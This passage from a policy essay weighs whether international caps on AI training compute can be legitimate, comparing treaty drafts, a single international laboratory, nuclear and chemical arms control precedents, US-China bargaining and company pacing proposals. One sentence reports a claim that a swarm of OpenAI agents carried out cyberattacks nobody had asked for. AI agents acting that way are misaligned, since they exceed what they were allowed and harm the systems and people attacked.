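|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected to represent the world's regions | the United States and China, with others possible later |
| Council decisions | usually by majority, without vetoes | by consensus, with a veto for each member over the technical body |
| Role of all the parties together | set policy and adopt the budget, with one vote each | attend a review conference every three years |
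| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | the agency decides; silence for 30 days means approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Transfers of chipmaking equipment | the agency assesses each one | the council must agree on each one |
| Amendments | no party may object | the council decides alone |
| Who pays | all parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | council members |

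Even the earlier draft privileged the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. They had automatic seats on the draft's council, so India would have had to win an election for a seat that France was guaranteed. But the five had no veto on the draft's council, and ten elected members could outvote them.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the newer design. They think power over the agreement should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement can work without the United States and China. They add that a small council can change the rules quickly, which matters when AI is moving fast. They also expect each government to insist on checking the other with its own intelligence services, so the newer draft builds on those services and centralises only what is necessary. They leave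 the choice of other council members to negotiation, but suggest states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

These are good reasons for some of the changes. If neither Washington nor Beijing would trust an international inspectorate to watch the other, an agreement that relies on one is unlikely to survive. Each would probably also demand a veto over changes to its own obligations. But these reasons don't justify giving the two countries the power to change everyone else's obligations, or making a Brazilian company wait without a deadline for both to approve its training run. The draft could keep the American and Chinese vetoes and also require a majority of the other parties for an amendment, as the NPT does. It could also restore the 30-day rule. Both changes would slow decisions somewhat, though the draft already lets the head of the technical body make urgent changes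 to the thresholds for thirty days without waiting for the council.

The suggestion about new council members may not reassure a state with no frontier developer, because if seats go to countries with leverage, such a state will be among the last to get one. Taiwan has more leverage over chip production than almost anyone, yet Scher and colleagues propose that it follow the agreement without formally joining, as it does with the NPT. It would then apply the rules without a member's standing.

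Miotti's treaty also bans existing models above the cap, and has all the parties meet at least once a year to review the training limits. It would do better than the MIRI draft on both the effect of the limits and the parties' say in them, and it would require far more of the leading states. The critics' case is therefore stronger against the MIRI draft than against equal caps in general.

### One laboratory above the cap

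Another way to prevent any country from keeping a lead is to put the most advanced work in a single laboratory that belongs to everyone. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one international institution be the only place where anyone may train models above the cap. *Taking control* adopted the idea, with a ban on development above 10²⁴ FLOP "except within MAGIC".

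Hausenloy and colleagues imagine a highly secure site in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and move on to more capable ones only if they succeeded. The first results would probably be scientific, such as medical discoveries, which the consortium could give to every member at almost no extra cost. If it later produced safe general-purpose AI, members would share the economic gains. A country with no AI industry would receive a share in the most advanced version of the restricted technology, which neither the MIRI draft nor the NPT offers it.

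How equal this would be depends on who is admitted to the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including everybody conflicts with security, and suggest broad participation in the ban but "narrow participation in the most advanced research". They also want the consortium to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Somebody would have to choose who takes part in the research, and a country left out would be promised future benefits from a laboratory it couldn't enter. That promise might still be worth having, especially if the country also got a vote on the consortium's budget and leadership.

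The exemption also weakens the argument for the cap. Supporters say that nobody may train above the limit because nobody knows how to do it safely. If that is true, an international laboratory doesn't know how either. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If the consortium can work safely above the cap, other countries will ask why they can't do so under the same precautions. Governments can explain a limit that is too dangerous for anyone to cross, but exempting a chosen group sounds very much like the distinction India objected to in the NPT.

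Hausenloy and colleagues could answer that one careful laboratory with no competitors is safer than several racing each other. That is plausible, and it would justify the exemption if the remaining danger were small enough. But other governments would have to trust the people who run the laboratory, and an early proposal for something similar failed for lack of that trust. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

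### What happened with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful test of whether equal rules reduce complaints of discrimination. It forbids every member to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and it required members with stockpiles to destroy them. Unlike the MIRI draft, it therefore takes away what the leading states already had. Its institutions are also more equal. Wasil and colleagues describe a conference of all the members, now 193, which elects a 41-member executive council. They also describe an organisation that sends inspectors to any member and supports the peaceful use of chemistry.

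One remaining complaint was about suppliers' export controls. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, some exporting countries formed the Australia Group, which informally coordinates export licences for chemicals and equipment that could help make such weapons. Many developing countries expected the new convention to replace the group. Article XI protects trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, and in 1992 the group's members promised to review their controls, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied with the convention, but they kept using them after 1997. Iran and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement argued that this was discriminatory, because a country that had given up chemical weapons and admitted inspectors still had to satisfy the export controls of a group it didn't belong to. They still argued this at the convention's review conferences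 decades later.

The objections did not end the Australia Group or keep many countries out of the convention. Iran joined the convention despite its complaints. India, which has always refused to join the NPT, also joined, declared a stockpile of chemical weapons and finished destroying it in 2009. In 2018 it became a member of the Australia Group. Equal duties and the destruction of existing arsenals seem to have been enough for nearly every government to accept the ban, while the argument over who controlled supply continued separately. India's case suggests that admitting a country to the group can do more to settle that argument than further promises from the group's members.

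Chemical weapons were easier to give up than advanced AI would be. Most armies had little use for them by the 1990s, and no country's economy depended on them. Chemical suppliers also have less power. The Australia Group's members license exports but approve many of them, and a country refused by one exporter can often buy an ordinary industrial chemical elsewhere or learn to make it. A country that wanted the most advanced chipmaking machines would have to buy them from one Dutch company, and under the MIRI draft it would first need permission from Washington and Beijing.

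## The view that supplier states will not bind themselves

An equal cap can answer the discrimination objection only if the United States and China accept one, and sceptics think they won't. Nearly all the companies that a cap would restrain are in these two countries. Each government treats AI as a contest with the other, and no outsider can make either accept a cap.

In September 2026, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said the United States should not cooperate with China on AI. His reason was that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

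The companies also have a lot to lose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices are betting on much better models. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop both companies from training anything as large as the models they already sell.

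Fear of a common disaster has not yet overcome these obstacles, though it might. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

### What each side would give up

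The United States has far more computing capacity than China, though estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own roughly fourteen times as much as all Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American export controls, instead compares the capacity installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It puts the ratio in 2027 at six or seven to one, or twelve to one if Washington enforced its controls on smuggled and rented chips and cancelled its licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

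To see how the American lead affects the bargaining, suppose that the United States and China each put the same share of their computing capacity into their largest training run. If the largest American run is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, near the high end of the estimates for 2026, a sixfold lead in capacity makes the largest Chinese run about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Terms of the deal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
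| Each country freezes at its own largest run | keeps a sixfold lead | stays second while the deal lasts |
| One cap at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | stops where it is | may grow sixfold and draw level |
| One cap at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, existing models exempt | keeps models six times above the cap | may not train models of that size |
| One cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, existing models exempt | keeps its larger models | keeps its smaller ones |
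| One cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, larger models withdrawn | gives up its lead | gives up less |

A freeze on AI training at today's levels would preserve the American lead. A cap below the level both countries have already reached would end that lead only if the owners of models above the cap had to switch them off. The United States has good reason to refuse that requirement, and China has good reason to refuse any deal that preserves the lead.

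A single cap at the American frontier, which looks like the obvious compromise, would tempt Washington to keep its chip controls after signing, while Beijing would want them lifted first. Starting from a sixfold gap, Chinese runs would reach the cap in about 13 months if they grew fivefold a year, the recent pace for frontier models (ln 6 / ln 5 ≈ 1.1 years). If tighter controls widened the gap to twelvefold and slowed Chinese growth to threefold a year, it would take about 27 months. The United States would also keep its larger stock of chips, which it could use to run more copies of its models, because the cap would limit only the size of each training run.

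Both sides may also expect to do better by waiting. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 range from a threefold American lead to a seventeenfold one, depending on how well Washington enforces its controls and how fast China's chip industry grows. An American official who expects the larger lead and a Chinese official who expects the smaller one both have little reason to stop now, so both could refuse limits even though their forecasts can't both be right.

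Still, rivals have accepted unequal freezes before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet. Washington accepted the lower number because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads. Congress approved the deal but asked that any later treaty set equal levels. China trails in compute, and it is hard to see what advantage elsewhere would make up for a compute cap in the way that bombers and warheads made up for fewer American launchers.

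### Who goes first

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the best-known case of a country offering to give up its lead. The United States then had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. In June its delegate at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan for an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

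Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls.

Under either sequence, one side would take the larger risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had their bombs. The Americans would still know how to make more after disposing of them. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

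Historians still argue about whether a better sequence would have saved the plan. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any terms. The Americans also did little to reassure Moscow, testing two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. The episode is therefore weak evidence that such offers always fail, but better evidence that a rival who must give something up at the start has little reason to trust the leading state's promise to do so at the end.

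A compute cap partly avoids this, because both countries can stop large training runs on the same day. But each would want inspectors in place before it trusted the other to stop, so China would have to reveal where its chips are while American companies were still training. The MIRI draft's stages follow that order. Baruch at least promised that the United States would eventually give up its bombs, while the draft exempts existing models.

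### Second place and the threat of throttling

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that put it "permanently in second place". They say the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

Washington can most directly restrict the trade in chips and rented computing. Rhodium Group's figures suggest that if Beijing refused a deal and Washington enforced its controls fully, China could face a twelvefold gap in 2027 and perhaps a seventeenfold one in 2030. Compared with that, accepting a single cap at the American frontier looks attractive, because Chinese companies could eventually train models as large as any in America.

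The threat works only if Beijing believes Washington would carry it out, and Washington's record is poor. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and by December it had approved the more capable H200. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, adds that Trump first asked for 20 percent and settled for less after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes this repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to race. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of a deal, but it makes a threat to cut China off less believable.

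Washington has since become tougher. Days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting American chips in overseas data centres. It also required licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of smuggling was high. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, notes that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. This discretion makes it easier to increase the pressure, but also easier for a company or a foreign government to persuade the secretary to reduce it.

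China can also restrict supply. It refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and it restricted exports of them during the tariff dispute of 2025. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade was already reshaping American chip policy, and that China didn't want the chips it was getting. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably end up with a muddled policy between strict controls and deal-making, partly out of concern about retaliation.

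Beijing would also have to believe that the throttling would end if it agreed. Little that Washington has said suggests it would. After Shenzhen, Trump wanted China to get only older chips and "would not mind" if it got none, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to sign. I think this is a bigger weakness in the remedy than the doubts about American resolve.

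A leading state might also bind itself without any generosity, because its lead frightens a nuclear-armed rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China, fearing what comes next, threatens war. To avoid war, the United States accepts a mostly one-sided agreement under which China checks that American development is moving slowly, perhaps in return for sharing older models or some of the economic gains.

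### What the companies asked for

The sceptics' case weakened somewhat in September 2026, when the heads of three leading American developers called for slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the fullest proposal. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

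Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed a coordinated slowdown and asked the American government to help arrange it. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", and ABC News reports that OpenAI scaled back its development that month. Elon Musk of xAI expressed similar views.

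Companies may want a government to impose a limit, although the sceptics assume that they will fight any limit. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, but it loses much less if they all stop together. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. For example, American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

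But Amodei's pacing plan sets no cap on training compute in FLOP. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the plan aims to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

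According to the follow-up, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law, and that Anthropic is delaying the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of models lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as proposed for the law, would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is a more serious delay but still doesn't limit how large a model may become.

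Chinese critics responded with a version of the discrimination objection. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's letter was an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". Whether or not that account of Amodei's motives is right, the proposal would strike Beijing this way because it openly keeps both the lead and the export controls. An equal cap would answer these critics better, but none of the three executives proposed one.

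### What the two governments agreed

Neither government took up the companies' request. Ten days before the September summit, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering".

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the United States and China used their summit in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The White House didn't explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

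A few days later six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though it allows that laws might eventually follow.

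Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported terms contain no ceiling on training, no inspections and no deadline.

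This is more than the two governments had agreed a year earlier, and an incident channel could be useful in a crisis. But it fits a pattern that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds in earlier AI diplomacy, where great-power rivalry reduces ambitious proposals to minimal pledges. Its example is the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which the binding commitment was to meet again.

### Whether a promise would last

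Even if an American president agreed to a cap, the Senate might still block it. Major arms agreements are usually made as treaties, which need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The United States and China both signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and China has never ratified it.

A president can avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president can leave it just as easily. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment of this kind, and Trump abandoned it in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Ratification gives only limited protection against withdrawal. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and thirty years later George W. Bush withdrew from it on six months' notice.

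An Act of Congress would probably do more than either. A cap would need one anyway to carry criminal penalties for American companies, and a president who leaves a treaty can't repeal a statute. But a president can decline to enforce a statute. In 2025 Trump repeatedly put off enforcing a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, even though the Supreme Court had upheld it.

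China's government can order its companies to comply without winning a vote, and it has no opposition party that might cancel the deal. But it can also reverse the order in private. China would therefore worry about an open American withdrawal, while the United States would worry that China could withdraw without anyone noticing for months.

An American withdrawal would be especially harmful to China. American companies would still have their chips, so they could resume large training runs soon after the agreement lapsed. With six times China's capacity, the United States could complete a given run about six times as fast. China's leaders would have to consider this before signing, even if they trusted the American president in office.

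Company lobbying adds to the doubt that the United States would bind itself. Huang personally persuaded Trump to drop a ban on chip sales to China in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Commerce restricted Megaspeed in November 2026, after the affair became public, and Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits. In these cases Nvidia was defending its foreign sales. It would presumably fight a cap on training harder, because a cap would threaten its much larger business at home.

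Voters may be moving in the other direction. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 amid a backlash against new data centres, and their leaders presented the result partly as a rebuke to the technology lobby. But the election was largely about Trump, and people who object to a data centre near their town may still want America to stay ahead of China, so the result is not a clear mandate for a cap. The new Congress could pass a law, but it would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

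### What would count as evidence

Summits and open letters require little sacrifice, so they give other countries little evidence that a government would restrain its own companies. A law that capped training runs in FLOP, imposed penalties, and did not wait for every other country to act would be much stronger evidence. So would a decision that forced a company to abandon a training run it had already planned and paid for. China's equivalent would be a published limit on firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek, with enough information about their chips for outsiders to check it.

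Washington could also say which chip controls it would lift, and when, if inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the cap. That would answer the Chinese suspicion that a slowdown is only another way to hold China back. It would also be a concession by American politicians, many of whom regard the controls as essential. Letting Chinese inspectors into a large American data centre would be even stronger evidence that the United States was willing to bind itself.

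Neither government had done any of this by early December 2026. A smaller test may come first, if Congress takes up Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The companies that asked for a slowdown in September would then have to decide whether they still want one with penalties.

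## The view that an unequal regime can be legitimate without equal limits

If the United States and China never accept a cap, supplier states could still limit everyone else and try to offer them enough benefits in return. The NPT gives this approach some support, since more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons joined it on unequal terms. On this view, a government judges a rule by what the government gains from it, and can reasonably accept a worse position than Washington's if it would be even worse off with no rule.

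### Why a country might accept less

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who helped run American non-proliferation policy in the late 1970s, defended the treaty's two classes in a 1985 essay for *Foreign Policy*, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". He argued that most countries would be less safe if anyone could have the bomb than if only a few could. In a 1987 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said that many states join because the treaty keeps their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons and provides for inspectors to check. These states also worry about the superpowers' arsenals, but Nye thought this worry was partly symbolic, while a neighbour's bomb was a practical problem.

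Suppose two neighbouring countries each value being the only one with the bomb at 4, neither having it at 3, both having it at 1, and being the only one without it at 0. Each does better by building it whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both build and end up with 1. If outsiders add a reward for abstaining that is worth more than 1, or an equally large penalty for building, both abstain and get at least 3. The superpowers' own arsenals may make both countries less safe, but they don't change this reasoning, so the two still gain from a treaty that leaves those arsenals alone.

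Nye thought inequality could last only on certain terms. In the interview he said it would be hard to keep up support for the treaty if the superpowers did nothing to rely less on nuclear weapons, though he thought other things also helped sustain the treaty. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) returns to his 1986 book and gives five conditions for keeping a nuclear deterrent. A state must limit the deterrent's purpose to self-defence, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and try to depend on the weapons less over time.

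In office, Nye had found it awkward to ask others for restraint without showing any. In 1977 the Carter administration decided not to open a partly built plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that would have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. Nye recalled the reasoning that if Americans thought this was dangerous and uneconomic, "we probably shouldn't do it ourselves" while trying to talk others out of it. Japan had a similar plant about to start and needed American permission to run it. It was still very unhappy because it wanted an exception, and the two governments bought time by studying safer ways to operate the plant. The United States, a supplier, had bound itself to the same rule, which made its position consistent but did not satisfy Japan.

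The argument about neighbours does not apply well to a compute cap. Supporters of a cap mainly fear the largest training runs, and nearly all of those are American or Chinese. A cap on everyone else might make Brazil and Argentina worry somewhat less about each other, but both would remain exposed to an accident in California or Hangzhou. The argument works better for dangers that grow as more people have a technology, such as the danger that terrorists will use AI models to help them make biological weapons. Brazil gains from a rule that keeps models with that ability out of circulation, even if American companies keep training large models.

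### Coercing a few and paying the rest

Coe and Vaynman's 2015 article *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* explains why the nuclear regime worked as well as it did. It describes the regime as part cartel and part bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union colluded to force some states to comply. Coercion takes considerable resources, so this was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily in return for what the bargain offered. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

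Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models proliferation as many local rivalries like the one above and derives the best mix of threats and bribes. States that lose little by complying join on the treaty's general terms, and those that lose more get side deals. The superpowers exclude and punish states that would cost too much to win over.

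The collusion developed gradually. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) describes how both superpowers gave up secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with allies. Soon afterwards they together created the IAEA. By 1977 they were cooperating in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where Nye led the American delegation and fifteen countries agreed on common rules for nuclear exports.

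This account mostly explains why states complied, and a state can comply with a cartel without thinking the cartel has any right to give orders. But it matters for the AI proposals because several of them would organise one bloc of suppliers against China. If Coe and Vaynman are right, widespread restraint needs the two leading powers on the same side, because otherwise a country that dislikes one supplier's terms can turn to the other. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips to be a full alternative, but it already offers cheaper models and hardware that many buyers may find good enough.

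### What the AI proposals ask of suppliers

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the political systems that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it, and that democracies should therefore aim to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper safety testing. Anthropic asks Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls, stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, and promote exports of American AI. None of these measures would limit training in the United States. Anthropic supports talks with China on safety, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead.

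A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for more regulation at home. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that any model above a computation threshold undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Like his later pacing plan, the proposal sets no ceiling on training, although he accepts that the most powerful systems may one day need stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials.

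Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, help defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the same standards, and ideally every country would join. A member would follow much the same rules as the United States, while China would face the restrictions without having agreed to them.

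Both proposals assume that democracies are safer owners of powerful AI. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, examines the same claim about nuclear weapons and finds it weak. Voters and legislatures restrain leaders who want a war, but leaders must decide so quickly whether to use nuclear weapons that even democracies give one person the power to launch them. Amodei warns of a similar problem with AI, which could let a government get around its courts and its own soldiers, and he wants new legal safeguards against that. If Congress doesn't pass them, his argument for trusting democracies is weaker.

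Other proposals look more like the NPT's exchange of restraint for access. In Hatz's summary, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) commits members to regulate the development of the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that don't take part. Under Haydn Belfield's "NPT for AI" (2025), an international agency would check each country's regulation of advanced AI, and only countries it certified could import advanced chips. Belfield also suggests that a partnership of the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs, so the agreement could apply the same regulatory checks to every country while only one group trained the most advanced models.

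The journalist Sebastian Mallaby proposes a narrower exchange in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. The United States and China would both stop releasing powerful open models, because users can strip them of their safeguards. They would then supply AI to any country that did the same. Mallaby's guest Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, doubted that China would agree, saying that Beijing sees arms control as a tool Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. McGuire also saw no need to offer China advanced chips in return, since no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build.

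| Proposal | What suppliers accept at home | What other countries get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no new limit on training | American AI to buy; tighter chip controls for China |
| Amodei | outside tests, and a government power to block release | chips and other benefits for states that meet the coalition's standards |
| O'Keefe | regulation of the most advanced AI | a share of the benefits for participants; restricted inputs for the rest |
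| Belfield | regulation that an international agency certifies | advanced chips for countries with a certificate |
| Mallaby | no powerful open models from the United States or China | a supply of AI for countries that also give up such models |

### A closed coalition

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, welcomes Amodei's domestic proposals but criticises the coalition. Ryan argues that a disease designed with AI would not stop at member states' borders, and that inspectors need access to dangerous sites, while a coalition of friends mainly gives them access to places its members already trust. Ryan adds that people expected to obey rules should have had some part in writing them. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although their hospitals and computer systems are among the most exposed.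 Ryan would start a process in the UN General Assembly to design verification, and would give vulnerable states a central part in setting testing standards.

Amodei could answer that a small group can start this year, while the General Assembly might take a decade, and that his coalition is meant to grow. That is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't do much to answer the complaint about who writes the standards, because a country that joins in 2030 would be accepting ones that others wrote in 2027. The founders could promise newcomers a vote on revising them, and would give up little by doing so if they really want everyone to join.

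### Access that a supplier can take back

A government that gives up large training runs in exchange for chips or models has to ask how long the supply will last. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur for thirty years. India's explosion of a nuclear device in 1974 gave Washington a serious reason to change the terms, but it did so unilaterally, through a 1978 law that stopped such exports to any country that did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Carter offered to help India's civilian programme if it accepted, and even suggested helping with a heavy water plant. India refused, partly because it associated inspection of all facilities with the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. American deliveries ended in the early 1980s, well before the thirty years were up.

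AI access can end much faster. McGuire pointed out that if Chinese developers depended on American cloud computing, Washington could "press a button and shut that all off", whereas a ban on chip exports takes years to have its full effect. He meant this as an advantage, but it gives a hospital system or ministry that relies on a rented model a reason to keep an alternative. Mallaby's bargain would remove the best alternative, a downloaded open model.

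Suppliers have good reason to want the power to withdraw access, since access they could never withdraw would give members no incentive to keep their promises. Nye thought a cut-off worked best as a threat, because carrying it out leaves little to negotiate about. The benefit also has to be large. When the United States ended aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, the sums were so small that, by Nye's account, the Pakistanis reacted with "well, so what".

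A workable bargain would need access that ends for states that cheat and continues for states that comply, with someone other than the supplier deciding which states have complied. Belfield's certifying agency could do some of this. Nuclear diplomats tried something similar with an international fuel bank, a reserve for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA still called it "nuclear apartheid" because he thought it would infringe on countries' right to make their own fuel. Iran had obvious reasons of its own to object, but Tannenwald found the general feeling widespread among countries without nuclear weapons, including many that were not trying to build any.

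Suppliers can also damage a bargain by giving its benefits to a country that hasn't accepted its terms. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let India buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. Countries that had given up weapons to get the same access could conclude that they had conceded too much.

### Consent, benefit or equal treatment

The people in this dispute often agree on the facts but mean different things by "legitimate". Two American allies showed the difference when Washington asked them not to make their own nuclear fuel. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing permanently in exchange for nuclear trade, apparently judging the offer by what it would gain. South Korea, asked for similar restraint a few years later, compared its treatment with that of other allies and objected that the United States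 let Japan and Europe enrich and reprocess.

If legitimacy comes from consent, a cap can be as unequal as its members agree to make it. The United States could keep training without limit while Kenya accepted 10²⁴ FLOP, if Kenya signed freely. But this standard gives the members no authority over a country that refuses, so it can't justify withholding chips from outsiders until they obey. A country that can get advanced chips only by signing also has little room to refuse, so its consent may not be free. And Kenya would have consented only to the terms it signed, so the MIRI draft's rule that two governments may rewrite everyone's obligations would not meet the standard.

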